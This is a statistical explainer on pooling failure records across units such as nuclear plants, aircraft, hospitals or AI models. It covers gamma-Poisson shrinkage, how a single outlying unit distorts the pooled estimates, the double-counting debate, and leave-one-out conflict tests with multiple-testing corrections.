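# Outlying plants and AI models in pooled failure-rate estimation: outlier tests, heavy-tailed populations and mixture populations

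## How failure rates are pooled across plants or models

A system's failure rate is the number of failures expected in a given amount of use, such as a year of operation. Engineers estimate failure rates from records of past failures to judge how likely an accident is. A well-run plant may go ten years or more without a failure of the most serious kind, so analysts often pool the records of a group of similar systems to estimate the rate of each member. Nuclear risk assessment has used pooling for decades. The same statistical methods apply wherever failures are few, whether the members of the group are pumps, hospitals or AI models. These methods depend on the members being reasonably alike, so a member that differs too much from the others can make the estimates unreliable.

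Each member of the pooled group is a *unit*. A unit's *exposure* is the operating time, or the number of demands, over which its failures were counted. A demand is an occasion when the unit has to work, such as an order to start for a standby pump, or perhaps a single task for an AI model.

### Rates and counts

The simplest model of a failure record has one unknown, the unit's true rate λ. If failures arrive independently of one another and the rate stays constant, the number of failures x in an exposure T follows a Poisson distribution:

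P(x) = e^(−λT) (λT)^x / x!

The mean and variance of the count are both λT. The obvious estimate of λ is x/T, the unit's failures divided by its exposure. This *own-record estimate* uses no data from other units.

Suppose a unit has failed twice in two years, so its own-record estimate is one failure a year. A unit with a true rate of only 0.3 a year would fail at least twice in two years about 12% of the time, and a unit with a true rate of 3 a year would fail no more than twice about 6% of the time. Both rates are plausible, though they differ tenfold. The standard 90% confidence interval for this record runs from 0.18 to 3.1 failures a year. For a unit with no failures, the own-record estimate is zero, which is implausible because any pump can eventually fail.

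The estimate from a unit's own record improves slowly with more exposure. Its standard error, as a fraction of the true rate, is 1/√(λT), so reducing it to 10% takes about a hundred expected failures. A unit that fails once every ten years on average would need a thousand years of operation to reach that number.

### A population of rates

An analyst with records from many units can divide total failures by total exposure and use that rate for every unit, or estimate each unit's rate from its own records and accept noisier estimates. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, recommend the common rate when the units seem to fail about equally often, separate rates when they clearly differ, and a compromise between the two in intermediate cases.

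Most real groups fall in between. One of their data sets covers air-conditioning failures on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft. The best aircraft had 2 failures in 623 hours and the worst had 30 in 1,788 hours, a rate about five times as high. Chance would produce some of that spread, but if all 13 shared one true rate, a statistical test shows that differences this large would occur only about 2% of the time. So the aircraft's true rates probably did differ, though by less than the raw rates.

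The compromise needs a *population distribution*, an assumed spread of true failure rates across the units in the group. Each unit's true rate is treated as a draw from this distribution, and its number of failures follows the Poisson formula with that rate. Failure counts therefore differ between units both because their true rates differ and because of chance.

Treating the rates as draws from one distribution makes sense only if the units are *exchangeable*, meaning that, apart from their records, the analyst knows nothing that distinguishes their risks. Formally, swapping the units' labels before seeing any data would not change the probabilities the analyst assigns. The analyst may still be sure that some exchangeable units have higher rates than others, as long as she can't tell in advance which ones.

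Failure rates are not exchangeable if the analyst already has reason to expect them to differ, for example because some pumps run hotter than others or get less maintenance. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suggest extending the model with a regression on such factors. Rates can also change over time. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*, performance at US nuclear plants has generally improved since the 1980s and early 1990s, and the laboratory's 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data so that older, worse years would not affect the current estimates. Exchangeability is a judgement about what the analyst knows, and a wrong judgement may not be obvious from a handful of failures.

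### The gamma-Poisson estimate

In the standard pooling model, the failure rate λ follows a gamma distribution across the population. The distribution covers the positive numbers, and its density either has a single peak or falls steadily. With shape a and rate b, the density at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), the mean is a/b and the variance is a/b². When λ is measured in failures per year, b is measured in years.

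Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh are frank that the gamma has no deep justification here and that its attraction is mathematical convenience. (Other population distributions leave more room for extreme rates, or add a separate group of bad units.) The convenience is considerable. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of data, multiplies the population density by the Poisson probability of the unit's record. The result is proportional to

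λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

and this is another gamma distribution, with shape a + x and rate b + T. It describes what the analyst should now believe about that unit's rate. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

(a + x) / (b + T)

One way to read the formula is that the population supplies an imaginary earlier record of a failures in b years, which the analyst adds to the unit's real record. A little algebra turns it into a weighted average:

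(a + x)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] × (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] × (x/T)

The estimate for a unit is a weighted average of the population mean a/b, with weight b/(b + T), and the unit's own-record estimate x/T, with weight T/(b + T). *Shrinkage* is the movement of this estimate from the unit's own record towards the population mean.

The running example uses a = 2 and b = 20 years, which gives a population mean of 0.1 failures per unit per year. Nine units in ten have true rates between about 0.018 and 0.24 a year, and about one in 2,000 has a rate above 0.5.

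These values are close to those from a real case. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, fitted a gamma distribution to 23 records of loss of offsite power, in which a nuclear plant loses its supply from the grid. The fitted distribution had a shape parameter of 2.1 and a rate parameter of 23 years, with a mean of 0.09 events a year.

An ordinary unit in the running example has two failures in ten years. Its own record gives an estimate of 0.2 failures a year, twice the population mean. The weight on the mean is 20/(20 + 10), or two thirds, and the pooled estimate is (2 + 2)/(20 + 10) = 0.133 a year. The 90% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.26, compared with 0.04 to 0.63 from the unit's own record alone.

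With a longer record the same raw rate would count for more:

| Failures | Exposure (years) | Own-record estimate | Weight on population mean | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.180 |

Shrinkage can also change which unit looks worst. In Kelly and Atwood's data, one source had one event in 3.9 years, a raw rate of 0.25 per year, and another had five events in 21.5 years, a raw rate of 0.23. With the fitted population, the formula gives estimates of 0.12 for the first source and 0.16 for the second. This reversal seems right, because five events are much harder to attribute to chance than one.

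If the assumed population is correct, the gain from pooling can be calculated exactly. For units in the running example with ten years of exposure each, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the own-record estimate is 0.100 failures a year. Ignoring the records and using the population mean for every unit lowers the error to 0.071, and the pooled estimate lowers it to 0.058. These figures are averages over units drawn from the gamma population and do not apply to a unit from outside it.

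For failures counted per demand, the equivalent model uses a binomial distribution for the count and a beta distribution for the population, and it shrinks estimates in the same way. When failures are rare, the Poisson version, with demands in place of years, is a close approximation.

### Where the population comes from

In practice, the analyst doesn't know a and b and has to estimate them from the group's records. This is the only way one unit's record affects another's estimate. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, state formally that if the population's parameters were known for certain, failures at other plants would not affect the estimate for the plant of interest.

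The fit separates real differences between units from chance variation. The variance of a unit's own-record estimate is the population variance plus a Poisson part, which equals the population mean divided by the unit's exposure. An analyst can therefore estimate the population variance by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the observed variance of the own-record estimates. For a gamma population, b is the mean divided by the variance, so for a given mean, a larger population variance gives a smaller b and weaker shrinkage.

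*Empirical Bayes* methods turn this into point estimates of a and b, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable. The analyst then puts those values into the formula as if they were exact. This understates the uncertainty about the population, and some software corrects for it. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* documents one such program, which keeps each plant's mean the same and widens the interval around it. If the data show no sign of real differences between plants, b can grow without limit during the search. The program stops when b exceeds the total exposure in the data set and reports a population concentrated at a single rate.

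*Two-stage* or *hierarchical Bayes* methods give a and b a probability distribution, called a hyperprior, and average the unit's estimate over all the plausible values of a and b. The intervals tend to be wider because they include uncertainty about the population. On the offsite-power data, Kelly and Atwood got a mean of 0.09 and a 90% interval of 0.02 to 0.20 with either method, but they warn that the two methods will not always agree so well.

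Pooling is harder when the group is small. Bunea and colleagues point out that longer operation sharpens each plant's record but adds no plants, so with ten or so in the group the hyperprior always affects the estimates. They also examined records from twelve plants and found that the likelihood of a and b had no peak, only a long ridge along which both could increase together. Such data can determine the population mean, a/b, fairly well but leave b, which sets the strength of the shrinkage, poorly determined. Earlier work that they cite found that changing where the ridge was cut off could change the median estimate by a factor of five.

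The method is nonetheless in routine use. Kelly and Atwood trace its use in risk assessment to Stan Kaplan, an American risk analyst. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983), Kaplan used Bayes' theorem first to build a generic distribution and then to specialise it to a particular machine. Several US utilities commissioned risk assessments that followed this approach, and two-stage models were used in the German and Swedish reliability data banks. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives industry-wide gamma distributions for the rates at which components fail and accident-starting events occur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US federal safety regulator, uses these distributions in its risk models of the country's commercial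 plants.

### When a unit does not belong

These calculations assume that every unit's true rate comes from the same population. An *outlying unit* is one whose true rate does not fit the population distribution that describes the others. Its record is still used to fit a and b, so it can shift them and change the estimate for every other unit. The formula also shrinks the outlying unit's own estimate as it would an ordinary unit's, because the weight b/(b + T) depends on exposure and not on how unusual the failure count is.

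In the running example, the unit with two failures in two years has a pooled estimate of 4/22, or 0.18 failures a year. That estimate is sensible if the unit is ordinary and has had bad luck, but it is more than five times too low if the unit really does fail once a year. An analyst who pools therefore has to ask how an outlying unit's estimate is affected by pooling, and how much that unit distorts the estimates for the others.

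## What one outlying unit does to a pooled estimate

### How a low-rate population hides a high-rate unit

Suppose the unit with two failures in two years has a true average rate of one failure a year, the same as its observed rate. Under the running example's population (a = 2, b = 20 years), its pooled estimate is only 4/22, or 0.18 failures a year. The analyst would therefore expect about one failure over the next five years, while the unit would have five on average.

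The interval around the estimate does not show how far the estimate is from the true rate. After two failures in two years, the distribution for the unit's rate is a gamma with shape 4 and rate 22. Its 90% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.35 a year, and the probability of a rate above 1.0 under this distribution is less than one in a million. The interval from the unit's own record, 0.18 to 3.1, is much wider but contains the true rate.

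The trouble starts before any data arrive. For a gamma distribution with shape 2, the probability of a rate above λ is

e^(−bλ) (1 + bλ)

With b = 20 and λ = 1.0 this is 21e^(−20), so an analyst who adopts this population in effect assumes that only about one unit in 23 million is this bad. No set of plant records could support that assumption. Kelly and Atwood's offsite-power data, which gave a similar gamma, had 23 records. These give some information about the middle of the population, but the figure for the far tail comes almost entirely from the gamma formula.

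Even a very bad record doesn't override the population if the exposure stays the same. With 20 failures in two years, the own-record estimate is 10 a year and the pooled estimate is 22/22, or 1.0. With 200 failures in the same two years, the estimates are 100 and 9.2. As failures increase, the pooled estimate approaches a fixed fraction of the own-record rate, T/(b + T), which here is one eleventh.

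Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, call an estimate *tail-robust* if the gap between it and the observed count shrinks to zero as the count grows. Estimates from the plain gamma-Poisson model are not tail-robust, because the gap grows in proportion to the count. Their example is crime mapping, where most districts have few crimes and a handful are hotspots. They warn that an analyst may overlook the hotspots because the gamma prior shrinks all counts uniformly.

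This happens because the model in effect adds an imaginary earlier record to the unit's real one. For high rates, the gamma density falls roughly as e^(−bλ), which is also the probability that a unit with failure rate λ runs for b years without a failure. The model therefore treats the unit as if it had already run for 20 years with few or no failures, and it gives those years full weight however badly they fit the two years of real data.

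Longer exposure helps because the imaginary years then count for less. After T years, the pooled estimate for a unit that fails once a year averages (2 + T)/(20 + T). This average reaches half the true rate after 16 years and 90% of it after 160.

### How an outlying unit distorts the group

So far the population has been fixed in advance. When the analyst instead fits it to the group's own records, an outlying unit can change the fitted population.

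Take ten units with ten years of exposure each. Nine have had one failure and the tenth has had 20, so the own-record rates are nine values of 0.1 a year and one of 2.0. The simplest way to fit a and b, known as *moment matching*, subtracts the chance variance from the observed variance. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh call the method crude but very convenient. It takes four steps here:

1. The mean of the ten rates is 2.9/10 = 0.29.
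2. Their sample variance is 0.361.
3. Chance accounts for 0.29/10 = 0.029 of that, which leaves a population variance of 0.332.
4. So b is 0.29/0.332 = 0.87 years, and a is 0.29 × 0.87 = 0.25.

The predicted rate for a unit with no record is the population mean, so the one outlying unit has roughly tripled it, from 0.1 to 0.29. An operator starting up an eleventh unit would plan for about three times the failure rate seen at nine of the ten existing units.

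The estimates for the nine ordinary units barely change. Each is 1.25/10.87, or 0.115 a year, close to the unit's own record. That closeness is a problem because it comes from having almost no pooling. The weight on the population mean is 0.87/10.87, or 8%, instead of the two thirds that the running example's population would give. For units that do come from that population, pooling with a = 0.25 and b = 0.87 years gives a typical error of 0.093 failures a year, compared with 0.100 without pooling and 0.058 with the correct values.

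The distortion can also make units look too safe. The fitted gamma has to put a lot of probability near zero to reach as far as 2.0 while keeping most units low. It implies that about one unit in twenty fails less than once in 100,000 years, which is implausible for a pump. An ordinary unit that happens to have no failures in ten years gets an estimate of 0.25/10.87, or 0.023 a year, whereas the running example's population would give it 2/30, or 0.067.

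These results depend partly on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood, applied to the same ten records, gives the same mean of 0.29 but a larger b, about 2.7 years. The larger b restores a little of the pooling, but this pulls the estimates for the ordinary units up to 0.14, further from the 0.1 that their records suggest, and the prediction for a new unit is just as bad.

Leaving the outlying unit out of the fit reduces the estimated population to a single rate of 0.1, with b infinite. The other nine units all have a rate of 0.1, so their sample variance is zero, although chance alone should have produced a variance of 0.01. The moment formula therefore gives a negative population variance, which the analyst has to replace with zero.

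That result is reasonable for the nine units but badly wrong for the tenth. If the analyst estimates the outlying unit's rate from this population, the formula puts all the weight on the population mean and gives 0.1 failures a year, although the unit has averaged two a year for a decade. The probability that a unit with a true rate of 0.1 a year would fail 20 or more times in ten years is less than one in a billion billion. The formula does not account for this because a population with no spread gives every unit the same rate. Treating the common rate as slightly uncertain, with the weight of nine failures in 90 years, raises the estimate only to 29/100, or 0.29 a year.

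Real counts would usually vary more than these nine identical ones, but the fit collapses in the same way whenever the counts in a small group vary no more than chance would produce. This can easily happen when units average about one failure each, even if their true rates differ.

| Population used | New unit | Ordinary unit (1 failure in 10 years) | Outlying unit (20 failures in 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
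| Fitted to all ten units | 0.29 | 0.115 | 1.86 |
| Fitted to the nine ordinary units | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Running example (a = 2, b = 20 years) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

Including an outlying unit in the fit gives an estimate for that unit that is about right, but makes the estimates for the rest of the group worse. The group's estimates look sensible if the unit is left out, but then the results no longer include it.

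### The dispute over double counting

The tenth unit's estimate changes almost twentyfold, from 0.10 to 1.86, depending on whether its own record is used to fit the population it is then judged against. Reliability analysts have argued about this choice under the name of double counting.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, and his co-authors object that, as Bunea and colleagues put it, most empirical Bayes methods use the data of the plant of interest twice, first to estimate the prior and then again in the Poisson likelihood. They mainly criticized a moment-matching method that Jussi Vaurio had proposed in 1987. In the pooled estimate (a + x)/(b + T), the plant's count x appears directly and also affects a and b, because the prior is estimated from data that include x.

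A companion paper, *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003), used made-up records to compare Vaurio's method with its own two-stage model, which divides the range of possible rates into a few cells and estimates how likely a plant is to fall in each. In one case, five plants had five failures each in 10,000 hours and the plant of interest had none. Vaurio's method gave that plant 5.8 failures per 100,000 hours, and the two-stage model gave it 13. The paper calls the lower figure non-conservative, meaning that it errs on the unsafe side, and suggests that the double use of the data may contribute. This is weak evidence about the effect of double use, because the two methods also assume populations of different shapes.

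The result was different in the reverse case, which matters more for a hidden high-rate unit. When the five other plants had no failures and the plant of interest had five, Vaurio's method gave 49 per 100,000 hours and the two-stage model gave 50, compared with the plant's own observed rate of 50. The plant's own count had helped to widen the estimated distribution of rates across plants so much that little shrinkage remained.

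A full two-stage calculation shows what the correct use of the data is. Write q for the population's parameters, x₀ for the count at the plant of interest and x₁ to xₙ for the counts at the others. Bunea and colleagues make two assumptions. Once q is known, the other plants carry no further information about this plant's rate λ₀, and once λ₀ is known, nothing else bears on x₀. It follows that

P(λ₀ | all counts) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀) × ∫ P(λ₀ | q) P(q | x₁, …, xₙ) dq

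The integral is the prior for the plant of interest. It uses data from the other plants only, and the plant's own count enters once, in the first factor. Kurt Pörn's two-stage model, used in the Swedish reliability data bank, relies on the same independence assumptions, so a plant's own record is used only once there too. Cooke's complaint therefore applies to the empirical Bayes shortcut but does not apply to a two-stage model like Pörn's.

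But the same probability can also take this form:

P(λ₀ | all counts) = ∫ P(λ₀ | x₀, q) P(q | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) dq

The two expressions are equal, even though x₀ now helps to fit the population and so seems to count twice. Including x₀ in the fit multiplies the probability of each q by P(x₀ | q), and updating λ₀ for that q divides by the same quantity, so the two factors cancel. Using a unit to help fit its own population is therefore not a mistake in itself, provided that the analyst averages over all plausible populations.

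The shortcut is to replace that average with a single best-fitting population. If the analyst fits it to all the units, she treats the population as known for certain, even though x₀ partly shaped the fit. If she leaves out the unit of interest, she avoids this problem but loses the information x₀ provides about the population, which may be substantial when the unit is an outlier.

Suppose the analyst of the ten units considers only two populations, equally likely at the start, one in which every unit has a rate of 0.1 and one in which rates follow the wide gamma with a = 0.25 and b = 0.87 years. The nine ordinary records favour the single rate by about 19,000 to 1. If she then adopts the single rate, her estimate for the outlying unit is 0.1. If she keeps both populations, the outlying unit's 20 failures favour the wide gamma by about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1, so the combined odds favour it by about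 a trillion to one. Her estimate for the outlying unit is then 1.86, and she has used its record only once.

So averaging rescues the outlying unit, at least in this example. It does nothing for the others. All ten units share whichever population the data favour, so the nine get the wide gamma as well, along with its useless prediction for an eleventh unit. A real two-stage model averages over a continuous range of populations, and in a group this small the answer also depends on the hyperprior. (Records held back from the fit offer a more direct check, and "Comparisons on real plant records" covers a held-out test on US reactors.)

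### Total error and the error for one unit

Statisticians have strong theorems in favour of pooling, but these are about total error across the group, so pooling can still go this wrong for individual units.

The best known goes back to Charles Stein, who worked with normally distributed measurements instead of failure counts. Suppose there are k unknown means, and one measurement X of each, with a standard error of 1. The own-record estimates are the measurements themselves, and their expected total squared error is k. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a rule that moves every measurement towards a guess μ:

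estimate = μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (X − μ)

S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their guesses. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews the result that, with three or more means, the expected total squared error of this rule is below k whatever the true means are. The result doesn't depend on the means coming from any population, so it still holds when one of them is an outlier.

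The theorem holds even with an outlier because the rule shrinks less when the measurements are widely scattered. One distant measurement makes S large, which makes (k − 2)/S small for every unit. This removes most of the pooling, as it did for the ten units above, and keeps the total expected squared error below k. The theorem does not specify how that error divides among the units. According to Efron and Morris, the expected squared error for a single mean can be as much as k/4 times that of its own measurement.

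A rough calculation shows where k/4 comes from. Let one mean lie d standard errors from its guess and all the others lie exactly on theirs. For large k, S is about k + d², so the rule moves the outlying estimate by about kd/(k + d²). This is greatest when d = √k, where it equals √k/2. The square of that is k/4, so the possible harm to one unit grows with the size of the group. With 18 units, the harm is greatest at about four standard errors. A unit at that distance is far enough from its guess for shrinkage to add a large error, but not far enough to make S so large that the shrinkage nearly stops.

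Efron and Morris tested Stein's rule on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used it to predict the players' batting averages (hits per time at bat) for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, known from other years to be an exceptional hitter, because they wanted at least one extreme case. On the transformed scale they used, the rule cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and came closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players.

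Clemente was one of the other three. He hit .400 in his first 45 times at bat and .346 afterwards, but the rule predicted .290, which would make him only slightly better than the rest. The raw average was too high by .054 and the pooled estimate too low by .056, so pooling was only slightly less accurate in this case, but its estimate did not show that he was exceptional.

Thurman Munson, whose average rose from .178 to .316, had the largest error under either method. Stein's rule predicted .244 for him and halved the error on the transformed scale. An analyst who had taken Munson's poor start as a sign that he didn't belong with the others, and had predicted from his record alone, would have made the worst prediction in the group. Nobody could tell from 45 times at bat that Clemente's start reflected his ability and Munson's was mostly bad luck. The evidence that set Clemente apart came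 from earlier seasons, so the 18 players were not exchangeable to anyone who followed baseball.

In the gamma-Poisson model too, pooling lowers the total error but raises the error for some units. With ten years of exposure and the running example's population, pooling lowers the expected squared error for any unit whose true rate is between about 0.027 and 0.37 failures a year, which covers 89% of units. Most of the rest have very low rates, which pooling somewhat overestimates. For a unit with a true rate of 1.0, the pooled estimate averages 0.4 and has a typical error of 0.61 failures a year, compared with 0.32 for an estimate from the unit's own record.

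In squared error, the gains on 41 ordinary units are enough to cancel the loss on the outlier. With 100 ordinary units and one such outlier, pooling would reduce the total error but still underestimate the most dangerous unit's failure rate by more than half. Squared error also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same size, though few people responsible for a reactor would consider them equally bad.

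Whether this counts against pooling depends on what the estimates are for. The field originally aimed to reduce the total risk over a series of similar problems by letting each decision draw on the data from all of them. Zhang's *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* traces it to work that Herbert Robbins presented in 1950. Efron treats the choice between individual inferences and one overall measure of accuracy as a main dividing line within empirical Bayes. A company that buys spare parts for a fleet of pumps may care mainly about accuracy across the whole fleet, while a regulator deciding whether one plant may keep running cares about the estimate for that plant.

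Morris (2012) shows that when errors are averaged over the population as well as over chance, a suitable rule can be minimax for every component. Roughly, no unit's average error is then worse than if it were estimated from its own record alone, whatever the population's mean and spread. In Morris's example, which uses hospital performance data, this guarantee covers a hospital only if it can be treated as a draw from the population, because the average is taken over all the true values that the population could have supplied. Efron and Morris had warned in an earlier article that the usual Bayes estimate has high risk when the true value lies far from the prior mean. They proposed capping the shrinkage, a method that "Limits on pooling when a unit's own record is short" covers. A cap limits the error for a unit that does not belong to the population, but the analyst may still want to identify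 that unit.

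## Statistical tests for a unit that does not belong

Including an outlying unit in the fit widens the estimated population, so the unit no longer looks unusual. The most direct tests therefore fit the population to the other units and check whether it could plausibly have produced the suspect unit's record.

### Testing one unit against the others

The test has four steps:

1. Remove the unit's record and fit the population distribution to the remaining units.
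2. From that population, calculate the probability of each possible failure count over the unit's exposure.
3. Add up the probabilities of the observed count and of every higher count.
4. Flag the unit if the total is below a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 0.05.

The total is the unit's *conflict p-value*, which measures how surprising its record is given what the other units predict for it. For a gamma population, the probabilities in step 2 follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows both for chance and for the spread of true rates:

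P(x) = [Γ(a + x) / (Γ(a) x!)] × (b/(b + T))^a × (T/(b + T))^x

Suppose the other units give the running example's population (a = 2, b = 20 years) and the suspect unit has had two failures in two years. The formula then reduces to (x + 1)(20/22)²(2/22)^x. The probability of no failures is 0.826 and the probability of one is 0.150. The probability of two or more is therefore 0.023, so the analyst would flag this unit at the 5% level.

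A p-value of 0.023 means that 2.3% of ordinary units would have a record at least this bad, not that the unit has a 2.3% chance of being ordinary. If one unit in a hundred fails once a year on average and the rest come from the running example's population, about 3% of all units will have two or more failures in two years, and only about a fifth of those will be outlying.

Leaving the tested unit out of the fit can change its p-value by many orders of magnitude. In the group of ten from the previous section, nine units had one failure each in ten years and the tenth had 20. If all ten records go into the fit, moment matching gives the wide gamma with a = 0.25 and b = 0.87 years, and the tenth unit's p-value is about 0.03, which is unremarkable for the worst of ten units. If the tenth unit is left out, the other nine appear to share a single rate. Even if the analyst allows for the uncertainty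 in estimating that rate from nine failures in 90 years, the tenth unit's p-value is about one in 70 trillion.

### Comparing two estimates of the same rate

The name "conflict p-value" comes from Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*. They distinguish units in the tail of the population from "divergent" units, which lie beyond its reasonable tails. Only divergent units cast doubt on the model. Their test compares rates instead of counts, using two distributions for the unit's true rate. One is predicted from the other units, and the other is based on the unit's own record with as little prior information as possible. The p-value is the probability that a random draw from the unit's own distribution is no higher than a random draw from the predicted one.

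For a Poisson rate they recommend the Jeffreys prior, a standard "non-informative" choice whose density is proportional to λ^(−1/2). After x failures in T years, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape x + ½ and rate T. For the unit with two failures in two years, the test compares a gamma with shape 2.5 and rate 2 to the population's gamma with shape 2 and rate 20, and the p-value is 0.008.

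This value is well below the 0.023 from the counts, mainly because counts are whole numbers. The probability of two or more failures is 0.023, but the probability of more than two is only 0.003, and the Jeffreys prior gives a value in between. For counts, Marshall and Spiegelhalter include half the probability of the observed count, which gives 0.013 here. With so few failures, three defensible versions of the test differ by a factor of almost three.

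The versions converge with more data, and they agree exactly for normally distributed measurements with known variances. When the model is right, leave-one-out p-values are generally close to uniformly distributed, so about 5% of ordinary units have p-values below 0.05. Comparing rates has the advantage of working even in complicated models where no simple estimate summarises a unit's record.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied the test to open-heart surgery on children under one at 12 English hospitals between 1991 and 1995. The Bristol Royal Infirmary, which was the subject of a public inquiry, had 41 deaths in 143 operations, or 29%. The other 11 hospitals had a combined death rate of 11%. Bristol's p-value was 0.0019 when they compared rates and 0.0020 when they compared counts. To see whether the two p-values were close only because the counts were large, they divided all the numbers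 by ten and got 0.048 and 0.056.

The result was more sensitive to Marshall and Spiegelhalter's assumption about the spread between hospitals. Data from eleven hospitals give little information about that spread. When they assumed beforehand that hospitals were fairly similar, Bristol's p-value fell from 0.002 to 0.00001. Bristol stands out at either value, but in a less clear case the assumption could determine the result.

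A graph can show the same conflict without reducing it to one number. Scheel, Green and Rougier (2008), in *Identifying influential model choices in Bayesian hierarchical models*, plot where the plausible values of a unit's rate fall within the population and within the unit's own likelihood (the probability of its record at each possible rate). One of their examples is a gamma-Poisson model of ten power-plant pumps. If the values lie in the upper tail of one and the lower tail of the other, the estimate depends on the shapes of two tails that the analyst probably chose for convenience. In the running example, the pooled estimate of 0.18 is higher than the true rates of 88% of the population, but only 0.6% of the area under the unit's likelihood lies below 0.18.

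### Checks that use a record twice

Leave-one-out tests require a new fit for every unit. A *posterior predictive check* needs only one. The analyst fits the model to all the data, simulates new data from the fitted model, and sees whether the real data look unusual beside the simulated data. In its commonest form, each unit keeps the rate that the model has estimated for it, so the unit's record helps to produce the prediction that it then has to match. (This is a more damaging kind of double counting than the one that Cooke and his co-authors criticised, because here the record directly sets the unit's own predicted rate.)

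For the unit with 20 failures in ten years, the pooled estimate from the fit to all ten units is 1.86 failures a year. The model therefore predicts about 19 failures in another ten years. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.4, so the unit looks normal by this check. Bristol's p-value on the same kind of check was 0.23.

Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, show that a posterior predictive check can miss an outlying group. They simulated five groups of measurements, drawing one group's mean from a distribution centred on 5 and the other four from a distribution centred on 1. The outlying group averaged 6.96, and the others averaged between 0.01 and 1.98. A posterior predictive check on the largest average gave a p-value of 0.41, while the *partial posterior predictive* check they recommend gave 0.01. The partial check divides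 the likelihood of the data by the likelihood of the test statistic, which removes that statistic's information from the fit.

They also simulated 1,000 data sets, each with ten groups whose true means followed a skewed lognormal distribution, while the model assumed a normal one. At the 5% level, the partial posterior check detected the mismatch in 42% of the data sets and the posterior predictive check in almost none.

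Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had helped develop posterior predictive checks, disagreed about the purpose of a check. Gelman (2007) argues in *Comment* that every model is wrong, so it matters little how often a test would reject a true one. He thinks a check should be used to learn how the model fails to fit, preferably from graphs. He also sees no need for uniformly distributed p-values, since a p-value of 0.2 simply means that, under the model, 20% of future data would be at least as extreme. He gives an example of a clear misfit that did not matter. In a set of election data, 12.6% of seats had switched parties, while the model's 95% interval ran from 13.0% to 14.3%.

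In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Bayarri and Castellanos say that they use p-values to measure surprise, not as formal rules for rejecting models. But they consider a technique bad if it gives p-values near 0.5 when the model is obviously wrong, whether the analyst looks at the p-values or at graphs. Passing such a check gives little reason to trust the model.

The two sides disagree less about how to find an outlying unit than the exchange suggests. Gelman agrees that a check on the population should simulate new groups instead of reusing the estimates for the existing ones. In Marshall and Spiegelhalter's calculations for Bristol, that change alone lowers the p-value from 0.23 to 0.024. Bristol's data are still used to fit the population at that point, and leaving them out lowers the p-value further, to 0.002. This last step matters because Bristol was one of 12 hospitals. Multiplying the p-values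 by 12 to account for testing every hospital raises 0.024 to 0.29 and 0.002 to 0.024.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter suggest first screening units by comparing them with new units simulated from the full fit, then running a leave-one-out test on any that look suspicious. For K normally distributed units with equal amounts of data, they show that keeping a unit in the fit reduces its squared discrepancy only to (K − 1)/(K + 1) of its leave-one-out value, or 0.82 for ten units. This result assumes that the population's spread is known. When the analyst has to estimate the spread from a small group, as with the ten units above, an outlier inflates the estimate and its discrepancy shrinks much more, so this kind of screen needs a lenient threshold.

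### Testing every unit

Analysts usually choose which unit to test by looking through the whole group for the worst record, which amounts to testing every unit. If ten ordinary units each run for two years, the probability that at least one has two or more failures is 0.21. The usual *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of units, so the running example's 0.023 becomes 0.23, and two failures in two years are no longer good evidence that a unit is outlying.

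The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, which is strict when there are many units. A common alternative is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and flags the units with the k smallest p-values.

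*Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (Ferkingstad, Held and Rue, 2017) combines this procedure with a much faster way to calculate conflict p-values. Integrated nested Laplace approximations (INLA) replace lengthy random simulation with direct numerical approximation. The paper's software fits the model twice for each group, once without the group's data and once with only those data. The second fit takes its prior for shared quantities, such as the spread between groups, from the results of the first.

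On growth records for 30 rats, the INLA calculation took 8.3 seconds, compared with 34 minutes by simulation, and gave nearly the same p-values. The smallest p-value, 0.0026, was low enough to flag that rat at a false discovery rate of 10%. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would not have flagged it, because 0.0026 multiplied by 30 is 0.078. INLA requires normal distributions at the population level, so an analyst of failure counts would have to assume that the log rates are normally distributed instead of using a gamma distribution for the rates.

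Neither correction fully solves the problem. The p-values depend on one another because any two tests share most of their data, and the corrections make real outliers harder to detect. Bayarri and Castellanos say that the only satisfactory treatment they know is to compare complete Bayesian models with and without the suspected feature.

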